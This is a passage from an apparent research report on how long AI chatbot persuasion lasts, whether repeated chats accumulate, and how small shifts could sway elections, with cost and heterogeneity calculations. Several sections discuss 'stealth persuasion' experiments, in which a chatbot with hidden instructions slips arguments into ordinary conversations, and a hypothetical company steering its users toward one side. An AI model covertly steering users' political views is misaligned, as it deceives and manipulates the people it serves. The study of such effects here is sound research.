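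Older research on repetition gives reasons to expect either buildup or fading. Repeating a claim makes it easier to process, and people tend to take that ease as a sign that the claim is true. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that this happens even to people who know the subject well. But *Effects of message repetition and position on cognitive response, recall, and persuasion* (Cacioppo and Petty, 1979) reports that agreement with a message first rose and then fell as people heard it more times. A chatbot can vary its arguments, so its users might take longer to tire of them than people who hear the same recording repeatedly.

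### How much of one conversation lasts

Researchers measure persistence by asking participants the original questions again later and calculating how much of the immediate effect remains. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their large British study of political issues, a month after participants' conversations with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, depending on the set of chats.

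The American presidential experiment had a similar result. According to Vargiu and Nai, roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. That is about one point of the 2.9-point gap between the two groups. They took this as evidence against the idea that the initial shifts were volatile and inconsequential, though most of the effect had faded by then.

The longest follow-up comes from the study that compared chatbots with expert humans. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted its participants again, and 2,782 of the 4,055 who had discussed political issues answered, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among these respondents, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

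The researchers had thought the AI's effect might fade faster than the humans' because its long, rapid messages gave people less opportunity to think of objections, and opinions formed with little thought tend to be less stable. Instead, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. These shares are rough: the confidence interval for the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the AI's share may be anywhere from about 3% to 26%.

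Velez and colleagues did not measure how long the effect of their overt basic income chat lasted. They had planned another survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the effect of stealth persuasion was so small. In their earlier pilot, a chatbot with hidden instructions defended social media, and they measured its effect over time. The effect was 0.17 SD while the instructions were in place, 0.10 three weeks later, and between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks. By about nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

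| Experiment | Immediate effect | Later effect | Delay | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media pilot | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o on UK issues | – | – | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | 2.9 points | About 1 point | At least a month | About a third |
| Velez and colleagues, social media pilot | 0.17 SD | 0.03 SD | About 9 weeks | 16% |
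| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI on UK issues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Same, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5–10 months | 5% |

### Effects that did not fade

An influential early experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), had a very different result. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, then argued against the evidence they had given. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still just as low two months later.

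Other researchers have since repeated the procedure. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes a close replication with several variations, including a control conversation on a topic such as cats versus dogs. The nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite suggest that debunking chats reliably reduce conspiracy beliefs. There is less evidence that the reduction lasts for two months. Hackenburg and colleagues compare their ten-month follow-up with earlier ones, and the only two-month follow-up they cite is from the original experiment.

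Conspiracy beliefs may stay changed because the chatbot refutes particular facts. People are unlikely to forget that a suspicious photograph has an innocent explanation, whereas those persuaded to favour a tax policy will soon hear arguments against it again. According to Rani and colleagues' summary of the follow-up research, the effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

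The social media pilot somewhat supports this explanation. Participants who had talked with the one-sided chatbot were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Eight weeks later, that difference was still 0.1 SD, more than half its original size. The smaller effect on beliefs about whether social media does more good than harm had disappeared. But these are only two of five questions, and the researchers had not preregistered the pilot.

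*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that grew over time. Fifty-three people recruited through the University of Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a milder judgement if the rating was above the midpoint and a harsher one if it was below.

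When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately and to 6.8 two weeks later. The results are good evidence that the shift lasted two weeks but weak evidence that it grew, although the paper's abstract describes the effect as increasing. The change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant, and only 47 people returned for the third. Teng and colleagues warn that subtle effects could accumulate into large changes over time, but the experiment did not test this because each participant discussed a given scenario only once.

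### What repetition would do if fading were steady

A simple model shows what these persistence figures imply for someone who has the same kind of conversation again and again. Suppose each conversation adds *d* points, and a fraction *r* of the total effect survives until the next one. The effect just after a conversation is then whatever survived from before plus *d*:

new effect = *r* × old effect + *d*

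The effect reaches its maximum, *d* / (1 − *r*), when the amount lost between conversations equals the amount gained in each one.

Take a conversation that moves people by 10 points, repeated once a month, with 40% of the effect surviving each month:

| Conversation | Just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10.0 |
| Second | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Third | 5.6 | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 6.2 | 16.2 |
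| After many | 6.7 | 16.7 |

Even after dozens of conversations, the peak effect is only two-thirds larger than after the first, and most of that increase comes from the second conversation. An election may also come well after a voter's last conversation with the chatbot. If the gap were a month, the voter would be 6.7 points from where they started, which is less than the effect of a single conversation measured immediately afterward.

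The result depends heavily on how often people talk. If 40% of an effect survives a month, about 80% survives a week, so by the same formula weekly conversations would eventually move people by 49 points. That would take someone from firm opposition to firm support, and no experiment has shown a shift close to that size. The formula unrealistically assumes that the tenth conversation moves people as much as the first. By then, the chatbot has already used its best arguments and the person has less room left to move.

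Weakening that assumption can reverse the conclusion. If each monthly conversation adds only half as much as the one before, the effects just after the first four conversations are 10, 9, 6.1 and 3.7 points, so the effect shrinks even though the persuasion continues. Anvari and colleagues had this kind of habituation in mind.

If an equally persuasive chatbot argues the other side halfway through each month, the person's opinion eventually swings between about six points in favour and six against. Their average opinion doesn't change, however long the two chatbots continue.

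### What changes if part of the effect is permanent

The model so far also assumes that people lose the same share of the effect every month. If 40% of the remaining effect survived each month, about 0.01% of the original would be left after ten months. The 12.9 points in the expert comparison would then have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point, but the researchers still found 1.9 points.

A slower constant rate doesn't fit either. To leave 14% after ten months, 82% of the effect would have to survive each month, about twice the share that remained after one month in the other British study and in the American one. Some of the mismatch could come from the studies using different models and issues. But the most natural reading is that an effect fades quickly at first and then much more slowly, perhaps because most people forget the arguments but remember a few facts.

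If the effect in the social media pilot had kept fading at the rate of the first three weeks, 23% would have been left after eight weeks and 20% after nine. The estimates were 35% and 16%, both too imprecise to rule out a constant rate.

The distinction matters a lot for repeated conversations. Suppose that 14% of each conversation's effect never fades, and the rest fades so that 40% of the total effect remains after one month. Each conversation with a 10-point effect then adds 1.4 points permanently, and these permanent parts add up as Abelson's hits do.

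| Monthly conversations so far | Effect if everything fades | Effect if 14% is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 20.7 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 29.1 |
| 24 | 16.7 | 45.9 |

*Scale points, just after the most recent conversation.*

After three conversations, the two versions are almost indistinguishable. After two years, one has levelled off at 17 points, while the other has reached 46 and is still rising. The second version has no limit on growth, so the forecast depends on an assumption about when new conversations stop affecting people. The permanent change is about 4 points if they stop after the third conversation and about 17 if they stop after the twelfth.

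The persistence figures can't narrow this down much. Given the confidence interval for the long follow-up, the permanent change after 12 conversations could be anywhere from about 4 to 31 points. The researchers measured the remaining effect only once, at a median of ten months, so it may still have been fading. In most cases, the effect also came from a single conversation on each issue, so we can't tell from it what a second or third would have added.

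### Experiments with repeated persuasion

The eight-week experiment on basic income comes closest to a direct test. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants about the policy every week while the stealth chatbot was running. None of the seven surveys detected an effect, and the estimates, which ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, showed no clear growth.

These surveys rule out the possibility that the effect of stealth persuasion was building toward that of the overt chat, 0.36 SD, because the later surveys would easily have detected it. But they could not have detected slow growth. Each week's estimate had a standard error of nearly 0.02 SD, which would have hidden a steady climb from zero to the final value of 0.034 SD.

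The experiment also involved little repetition. Over eight weeks, people in the stealth group averaged only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and more than half had none.

The differences by timing fit rapid fading better than accumulation. The estimated effect was larger among participants who had a recent opening for the topic, reaching 0.12 SD when the opening came on the day of the final survey. If an effect nearly vanishes between one mention and the next, *r* is close to zero and repeated mentions have little more effect than a single one. But the same-day group had only 289 people, and the researchers did not assign the timing at random.

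Participants in the expert comparison also had about four conversations each. Within a study, each conversation was on a different issue, so the results don't show whether a second conversation on the same issue adds anything. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

### Experiments with other aims

Repeated conversations could also lead users to trust the chatbot more, which might make its later arguments more persuasive. In that case, *d* would rise over time instead of falling. In the basic income experiment, participants' average trust in their chatbot rose slightly over the first few weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, before the persuasion began.

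Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied such changes directly, although they were not studying persuasion. On each of five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes asking a chatbot for advice about a new relationship topic. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had no personal information.

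With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. The daily increases were small, between 0.08 and 0.15 points on the rating scales, but over five days closeness rose by about 0.6 points. Most of these increases were about the same in all three groups, so the researchers attributed them to repeated contact rather than personalisation.

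After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the personalised chatbot presumptuous because it seemed to know about them before they were familiar with it. The gap narrowed over the following days, particularly for the chatbot with a survey profile.

These results make it plausible that a familiar chatbot would become more persuasive, but they don't show it, because nobody measured whether the chatbot moved people toward a position it favoured. Every group talked with a chatbot, so we can't tell how the ratings would have changed without one. The analysis also left out the roughly one in ten participants who quit before the fifth day, and these people may have liked the chatbot less. In the basic income experiment, stealth persuasion had a larger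 estimated effect on people who trusted the platform (0.060 SD) than on others (0.021 SD), but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults who had one conversation a week with an AI model for four weeks in spring 2025. Each person kept the same model and the same subject throughout, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original view.

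This schedule is suitable for studying accumulation, but the measurements are not. Carrillo and colleagues told the models to point out fallacies in participants' arguments and keep participants on the subject, but didn't give the models a position to defend. A participant could therefore move one way in the first week and back in the second, and report a large change both times. Adding up those reports would show a lot of movement in someone who ended where they began. The dataset also has no group that went without the conversations, and fewer than a third of the people who registered completed all four.

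In Rani and colleagues' month-long study, the chatbot discussed news items with 67 participants and tried to persuade them of the truth when they mistook a fake item for a real one or a real one for a fake. Their accuracy improved by 21% while they had its help, but when they judged new items alone, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start.

The researchers interpret the decline as a sign that people came to depend on the chatbot. If so, the effect built up over repeated conversations, but on a skill rather than an opinion. Each conversation covered a different news item, so the study can't show whether arguing about the same claim several times would have changed people's minds further.

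### An experiment that could tell the difference

The missing experiment would randomly assign people to different numbers of persuasive conversations on the same issue. It would also need to measure opinions after a delay, when the possibilities are easier to tell apart, because the immediate effect of each conversation would hide how much people had kept from earlier ones. The table shows what each version of the model implies one month after the third of three monthly conversations, if the first moves people by 10 points.

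| Assumption | Effect a month after the third conversation |
|---|---|
| Each conversation adds half as much as the last | 2.4 |
| Each adds the same, and everything fades | 6.2 |
| Each adds the same, and 14% is permanent | 7.8 |

A single conversation would leave 4 points after the same delay. Detecting the difference between 4 and 6.2 points would require nearly 3,000 people in each group if answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, or fewer if researchers adjust for people's initial opinions. Distinguishing between the last two rows would require about twice as many people, or a longer delay. After ten months, three conversations would leave about 4 points if part of the effect is permanent and almost nothing if it all fades.

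## From one person to an electorate

In a large electorate, a chatbot that barely changes the average voter's mind could still decide a close election if it reaches many voters and its influence favours one side.

### Votes per million

Suppose a chatbot talks with 5% of a million voters and raises its candidate's share of the vote among them by two percentage points. If a third of that effect lasts until election day, the number of votes gained is:

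1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 1/3 ≈ 333

The effect and its persistence are roughly what Lin and colleagues found in their American experiment, though they measured persistence in preferences, not votes. The 5% is an assumption. Because the estimated number of votes is the product of these numbers, halving any one of them halves the estimate.

Each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, since one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. The 333 switchers therefore change the margin by 667 votes per million, or about 0.07 percentage points. A person who votes instead of staying home changes it by only one vote.

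The table shows how many voters a campaign would have had to reach, on the same assumptions, to cancel out four real margins.

| Election | Winning margin (votes) | Margin per million votes | Share of voters to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, US president, 2000 | 537 | 90 | 0.7% |
| Georgia, US president, 2020 | 11,779 | 2,360 | 18% |
| Wisconsin, US president, 2020 | 20,682 | 6,270 | 47% |
| Poland, presidential runoff, 2025 | About 370,000 | 17,700 | Over 100% |

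In 2000, 537 votes in Florida decided the presidency, and a chatbot could have changed that result by reaching fewer than 1% of the state's voters. But Donald Trump would still have lost the 2020 election if he had won Georgia. In Poland, a two-point effect would have been too small to change the result even if the chatbot had talked with every voter. Each chatbot in Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment moved stated runoff votes by about six points, assuming the opposing chatbots contributed equally. With an effect that large, a campaign would have needed to reach 44% of voters to change the result, provided the other side did not respond.

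### How often a small shift matters

A campaign has to decide where to spend its money before it knows which elections will be close. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to finish anywhere from ten points behind to ten points ahead. A shift of 0.07 points changes the winner only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than that, which happens about once in 300 elections.

An influence is more likely to change at least one result if it operates in many races. Across 40 independent races like this one, the chance is about one in eight. A candidate's campaign usually works on a single race, whereas a company's chatbot talks with voters in all 40.

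### What the stealth estimate implies

In Velez and colleagues' experiment, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved votes on basic income by an estimated 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). This average already includes users who never encountered the topic, so multiplying it by the share who saw the arguments would adjust for exposure twice. Estimating the effect on an electorate only requires multiplying the average by the share of voters who use the chatbot.

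Another adjustment is needed because the stealth chatbot argued against each participant's own view, making supporters less favourable and opponents more favourable. Across a whole population, these shifts would largely cancel out. A company that wanted basic income to pass would argue for it to everyone, and could gain votes only from people who weren't already in favour. If users are evenly split, this halves the gain.

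If a quarter of voters use the company's chatbot, the calculation for a million voters is:

1,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1,250

If these people all switch from no to yes, the margin changes by 2,500 votes per million, slightly more than the margin in Georgia in 2020. At the ends of the confidence interval, the company would worsen its side's margin by 4,000 votes per million or improve it by 9,250. Given this range, the effort could be useless or could decide a close election. Velez and colleagues write that effects of this size "could matter in a close election".

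The more precise measure of attitudes leaves the effect on votes uncertain. In the overt chat, a shift of 0.36 SD in attitudes corresponded to 21 percentage points in votes. At that rate, the stealth shift of 0.034 SD would correspond to 2 percentage points, with an interval from zero to 4. The effect on a choice between well-known candidates would probably be smaller.

A larger experiment could narrow the range, but it would need about 37,000 participants to reliably detect a one-point effect on votes, compared with the 2,566 in this analysis. Few outside researchers could recruit that many people to use a chatbot for eight weeks, though a company with millions of users could easily run such a test.

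### Influence in opposite directions

An experiment on one campaign's messages measures what that campaign gains while its opponent's efforts stay the same. In an election, both sides usually campaign. If the two sides' chatbots are equally persuasive and each reaches 5% of voters, each side gains 333 votes per million from the other and the margin doesn't change. If one chatbot reaches 5% and the other 4%, the first side gains a net 67 votes per million.

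Campaigns would still have reason to use chatbots, because a side that stopped would lose votes. An experiment could correctly show that a chatbot wins votes for the campaign using it, even though chatbots as a whole have no effect on who wins.

Opposing campaigns might not cancel each other out if only one side had a good chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests now decided by human skill could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. A campaign with that access could then beat a rival that had a better case or more talented advocates. In their experiments, the AI moved people by about 14 scale points and professional canvassers by about 7. If one side used the AI and the other used canvassers for the same number of text conversations, the canvassers would offset about half of the AI's effect.

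The AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who disagreed with the policy. It was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial support and 3.7 points for those at the 75th, though people who already agreed had less room to move.

Having a somewhat better chatbot than the other side matters less. In the large British study of political issues, the best-known commercial models had effects between 8.6 and 11.8 points. If one campaign used the most persuasive of these models and its rival used the least persuasive, the first campaign's net effect would be only about a quarter of its effect without opposition. It could lose that advantage by reaching a quarter fewer people. Rival campaigns can usually rent the same models, too. The gap could be wider if a developer trained a model specifically to persuade and let only one side use it.

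So far, the clearest imbalance is in who is willing to use the technology. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), experts said Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. Companies selling AI texting services said their clients preferred not to discuss it publicly, so nobody outside the industry knows how large the difference is.

A company that steered all its users toward one side would be harder to counter. An opposing campaign can buy its own advertisements or run its own chatbot, but it can't add a reply to someone else's private conversation with ChatGPT or Claude. To offset this, other companies would have to steer a similar number of users the other way, and there is no reason to expect that they would. If several companies trained their models on similar material, their chatbots might lean the same way without anyone planning it.

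### What a persuaded voter costs

The number of voters a campaign reaches depends largely on the price of getting their attention. Chen and colleagues estimated that price in the 2025 paper whose two survey experiments found chatbots and videos about equally persuasive. They concluded that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning.

The calculation starts from the researchers' first experiment, on college tuition for immigrants. Five weeks later, support for the policy was still about 5 percentage points higher among people who had talked with the chatbot or watched the teacher's video. The researchers treated this as the lasting effect and counted each additional supporter as a vote.

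To estimate the cost of conventional campaigning, they used the price of unskippable YouTube advertisements. They assumed that only 1% of the video's effect would remain outside a survey, the lowest estimate from any of their 12 experts. One per cent of the 5-point effect is 0.05 points, or one vote for every 2,000 views. Campaign professionals put the price at $50 per 1,000 views, so each vote would cost $100.

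The researchers then tried three ways of getting people to talk with a chatbot:

- They spent about $200 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message.
- They ran similar advertisements offering $1 for a conversation. The advertisements and gift cards cost about $264, and 102 people wrote at least one message.
- They calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific.

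They assumed that each conversation would have the full 5-point effect.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per vote | Votes if scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 21,000 in a month |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | – |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 57,000 |
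| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 5,500 |

The chatbot comes out cheaper because the researchers cut the video's effect by 99% and left the chatbot's unchanged. They acknowledge both assumptions and describe the exercise as a way to find bounds. But readers can easily mistake the result for a finding that chatbots are cheaper.

With the researchers' other figures held constant, a vote from YouTube advertising costs $1 divided by the share of the survey effect that remains, or about $7 at the experts' median answer of 14%. The advertisements cost less per vote than all three chatbot methods if more than about 2% of the advertisements' survey effect remains. If only 14% of the chatbots' survey effect also remained, they would cost between about $340 and $530 per vote.

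Discounting the two equally may underrate the chatbot if people who choose to talk with it pay closer attention. But the researchers counted a single message as a conversation, while the typical participant in their experiments wrote four messages. Counting only people who wrote at least two would raise the $53 estimate to about $73. Chen and colleagues also found that people recruited through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people who came through Meta.

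The published version (*Journal of Experimental Political Science*, 2026) hardly changes the results. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives its range as $48 to $75, again compared with $100, and says the first experiment had 5,150 people instead of 5,198.

Newer chatbots might lower the cost. In Chen and colleagues' later tests, they were about 1.5 times as persuasive as a short video on immigration. If their lasting effect were also 1.5 times as large, the original cost range would fall to about $32 to $49, which is still more expensive than YouTube at the experts' median answer.

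### Which method reaches more voters

Chen and colleagues also concluded that conventional methods are much easier to scale. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked with all of them would gain 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people on Meta who saw the advertisement offering payment, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

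The table of assumptions supports the conclusion less clearly than the wording suggests. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million viewers. If 14% of the effect remained, as the experts' median assumption has it, the campaign would produce about 294,000 votes, far more than the 57,000 from Meta. If only 1% remained, which is the assumption that makes advertising cost $100 per vote, the campaign would produce only 21,000 votes and advertising would lose its advantage in scale.

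The estimate of 57,000 votes is probably too high, because the advertisements came from a university, and people may be more willing to respond to a university than to a campaign. Those votes would also be spread across the country. With about 155 million voters, as in the 2024 presidential election, they amount to roughly 370 per million voters, close to the 333 in the first calculation above.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at the AI texting firm Vector Political, told NPR that the firm had sent 2.5 million campaign texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one for every 100 texts, similar to the response to the Meta advertisement. If 25,000 conversations each had the American experiment's two-point effect, the total effect would be 500 votes at first and about 170 a month later, spread across all the firm's clients.

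Voters may also hold unwanted contact against a campaign. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examines this reaction in the US and UK by asking people to imagine a human campaigner or an AI chatbot trying to change their opinion. If an estimate of the cost per persuaded voter ignores people who turn against the campaign, it will be too low.

### What cheaper AI would change

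Chen and colleagues spent about five cents per conversation running the model, out of a total of $3.68 for people who came from the unpaid Meta advertisement. Almost all the rest went toward getting people's attention. If the AI were free, the cost per vote would fall only from $74 to $73 for the Meta group and from $48 to $47 on Prolific.

Cheaper AI matters more when it replaces human labour. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their professional canvassers a base rate of £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £33. A campaign would probably pay much less, but a human conversation would still cost far more than five cents. This saving is useful only when people are willing to talk. A campaign with more willing voters than its volunteers can talk to would benefit most.

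A company that owns a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy attention, because people already use it. At five cents per conversation, an effect of 5 percentage points would cost $1 per vote, and the company would pay most of that anyway to answer the user's question. However, the stealth experiment suggests that slipping arguments into ordinary conversations would have a much smaller effect, and the company would risk losing customers. Both are more serious obstacles than the price of running the model.

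### Scarce attention and settled views

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) makes the fullest sceptical case, arguing that fears about generative AI and elections are exaggerated. Many commentators had predicted serious disruption in 2024, when much of the world could vote. Simon and Altay conclude that AI mattered far less than traditional influences, including politicians' willingness to lie.

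Part of their explanation is that attention is scarce. AI can produce any number of political messages, but people don't have more time to read them. Voters already receive more political material than they can follow, and most rely on a few news sources they trust. AI messages would have to displace something else to have much effect.

They also argue that political views are stable. Many people acquire a party loyalty early in life and interpret later information through it. New arguments can shift their views slightly without changing their vote. Correcting a false belief about a candidate, for example, usually has little effect on support for that candidate.

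Two large experiments support the view that even heavy campaigning has small effects. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found small but statistically significant effects on turnout. Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election and detected no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates.

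Removing political advertisements takes away messages from both sides, so finding no effect may mean that the messages had cancelled each other out. The eight-month campaign promoted one side, so its small effects are better evidence that one-sided persuasion is difficult. But it used advertisements, which can't answer objections as a chatbot can.

Simon and Altay also argued that chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, but newer chatbots have since outperformed both short videos and expert humans in surveys. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), published by the AI news outlet Transformer, Simon accepts that AI is highly persuasive and calls this the "easy" part. Simon's main objection is now that someone has to get people's attention first, and that established views are hard to shift even then.

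Simon also cites the $48 to $75 range as evidence that persuasion is now, at least in theory, very cheap. His sceptical argument could have been stronger, given the assumptions behind the $100 comparison. Reaching one person with a chatbot cost Chen and colleagues about 50 to 75 times as much as showing one advertisement.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. This is a good argument against very large effects but a weak one against shifts of 0.07 or even 0.25 percentage points, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and nobody knows what an election result would have been without the chatbots. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, more cautiously concludes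 that AI probably doesn't yet surpass professionals outside experiments, but that its persuasive ability is hard to measure.

### Cheap arguments in large numbers

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft philosophy paper, McKenna doubts that AI will become irresistibly persuasive. He agrees with other sceptics that people are hard to persuade and may always be. But he worries that AI makes persuasive content easy to distribute on a huge scale only for those with the money and technology to build it. A few powerful actors could then supply most of the arguments that people use to discuss politics, even if each argument is honest and no better than a human's.

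*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* supports the emphasis on scale. It argues that some content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The chatbot evidence fits this pattern. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI was three times as persuasive as ordinary people typing to strangers, while a company with 25 million users could reach a thousand times as many people as a texting firm that holds 25,000 conversations.

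But producing more arguments does not guarantee more exposure. Simon and Altay point out that the internet already holds vast amounts of political material that almost nobody reads, and AI can add to it without gaining an audience. Both sides agree that exposure is the main constraint. Exposure remains expensive for most campaigns, as the Meta and texting figures show. McKenna's concern applies most strongly to companies that already have an audience, particularly if voters increasingly ask those companies' chatbots political questions.

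## Whether the average hides large changes in some people

An average shift of three points on a 0–100 scale could mean that everyone moved three points, or that one person in ten moved 30 points and nobody else moved.

| What the chat does | Average shift | Largest individual shift |
|---|---|---|
| Moves everyone up by 3 points | 3 | 3 |
| Moves one person in ten up by 30 points and nobody else | 3 | 30 |
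| Moves half of people up by 16 points and half down by 10 | 3 | 16 |

Few people would notice a three-point change in their own views, but a 30-point change can turn a firm opponent of a policy into a mild supporter. A chatbot that strengthened whatever each user already believed could push people far in opposite directions while leaving the average near zero. Researchers call such differences between people effect heterogeneity.

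### Why nobody can observe one person's effect

The effect of a chat on one person is the difference between the rating they give afterward and the rating they would have given at the same moment if they had talked about something else. Researchers can collect only one of these ratings. Repeating the experiment on the same person doesn't solve the problem, because that person has already heard the arguments.

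The rating from before the chat is a poor substitute for the missing one, because people's answers also change for reasons unrelated to the arguments. These random changes can be large. In the Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues, the regression results imply that people's later ratings varied around the values predicted from their earlier ones with an SD of about 17 points, compared with about 11 in the American experiment. Some of this variation may reflect uneven persuasion, but random changes of this size would be enough to produce many apparent conversions. The table shows the share of people whose rating would rise by at least 30 points if random changes follow a bell curve.

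| SD of random changes | No persuasion | Chat moves everyone by 3 points | Chat moves one in ten by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| 17 points | 3.9% | 5.6% | 8.5% |

In the bottom right cell, the chat had no effect on about four in ten of the people with large rises. Counting large changes is therefore informative only if researchers also count them in a control group.

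Researchers can learn much more about individual persuaders than about individual participants, because each persuader talks with many people. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans and calculated 318 separate estimates for the human persuaders. Taken at face value, three of these were significantly above the AI's average effect. If the humans had been as good as the AI, about 16 should have passed that test by chance alone, so the three were probably due to luck. Most participants discussed a given issue only once, so researchers can't average out the luck in one participant's change of opinion.

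### What the spread of answers reveals

Although researchers can't see the effect on each person, uneven persuasion can change how spread out people's answers are. A chat that raises everyone's answer by three points leaves the spread the same, while one that moves only some people usually increases it.

Statisticians measure this with the variance, which is the square of the SD. If a chat moves one person in ten by 30 points, those people are 27 points above the average effect of 3, and everyone else is 3 points below it. The variance of the effects is:

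0.1 × 27² + 0.9 × 3² = 81

If the chat changes the views of a random tenth of people, it adds to the existing variance in views. What researchers measure determines whether they can detect the increase.

| Measure | SD in the control group | SD in the persuaded group |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after the chat | 30 | √(900 + 81) = 31.3 |
| Changes from before to after | 10 | √(100 + 81) = 13.5 |

People's ratings differ so much to begin with that the extra variance from persuasion barely shows. When people are asked twice, most of their ratings change by much less than ratings differ between people, so the effect of the same persuasion is easier to see in the changes. For roughly bell-shaped data, a study would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the standard deviation of ratings from 30 to 31.3, but only about 100 in each group to detect a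 rise in the standard deviation of changes from 10 to 13.5.

The test also requires a group that nobody tried to persuade. Lin and colleagues' experiments on candidates had none, so persuasion may have affected some people more than others in both groups. The American results could still include large changes in a few people. The unexplained scatter of about 11 points corresponds to a variance of about 113. If each chatbot had moved a random one in 20 people by 30 points, the average effect would have been 1.5 points, close to the 1.4 per chatbot that the experiment implies. Those effects would have had a variance of 43, leaving 70 for random changes. The published figures don't show that this happened, but they fit it as well as they fit a tiny shift in everyone.

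The trial on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure gives a hint of large individual changes. Its 99 strong opponents all started with ratings between 0 and 20. If each had moved by exactly the average effect of 14.8 points, the standard deviation of their later ratings could have been at most 10. The regression results imply a standard deviation of more than 20, so some of these people must have moved a long way. However, that figure pools the group the chatbot tried to persuade with the control group, and doesn't show how much of the spread came from the chatbot.

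### Comparing the top of one group with the top of the other

Researchers can also sort each group's changes from lowest to highest and compare the groups at several points, called quantiles. The table continues the invented example, in which random changes have an SD of 10.

| Position in the group | Control group | Chat moves everyone by 3 points | Chat moves one in ten by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
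| 10th percentile | −12.8 | −9.8 | −12.2 |
| Median | 0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 90th percentile | 12.8 | 15.8 | 20.7 |
| 95th percentile | 16.4 | 19.4 | 30.3 |

*Change in rating from before to after the conversation, in scale points.*

If the chat moves everyone equally, the gap between the chat group and the control group is three points at every percentile. If it moves only a tenth of people, the gap is less than a point near the bottom of the distribution and about 14 points at the 95th percentile. Comparing quantiles can therefore show that persuasion is concentrated in a few people, even when the average and median effects look small.

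But the 14 points is a difference between two distributions, not the effect on any one person. Someone at the 95th percentile after a persuasive conversation might have been at the 40th after a control conversation.

Researchers know the full set of answers in each group but not which answers would have come from the same people. They can still put limits on how much the effect varies from person to person. It varies least if everyone would have the same rank in either group, and most if the ranks would reverse. These limits are called Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, after the mathematicians Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding.

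In the example, the changes have an SD of 10 in the control group and 13.5 in the persuaded group. Those two numbers alone are consistent with any SD of individual effects from 3.5 to 23.5, so the effects can't all be equal. The true SD is 9.

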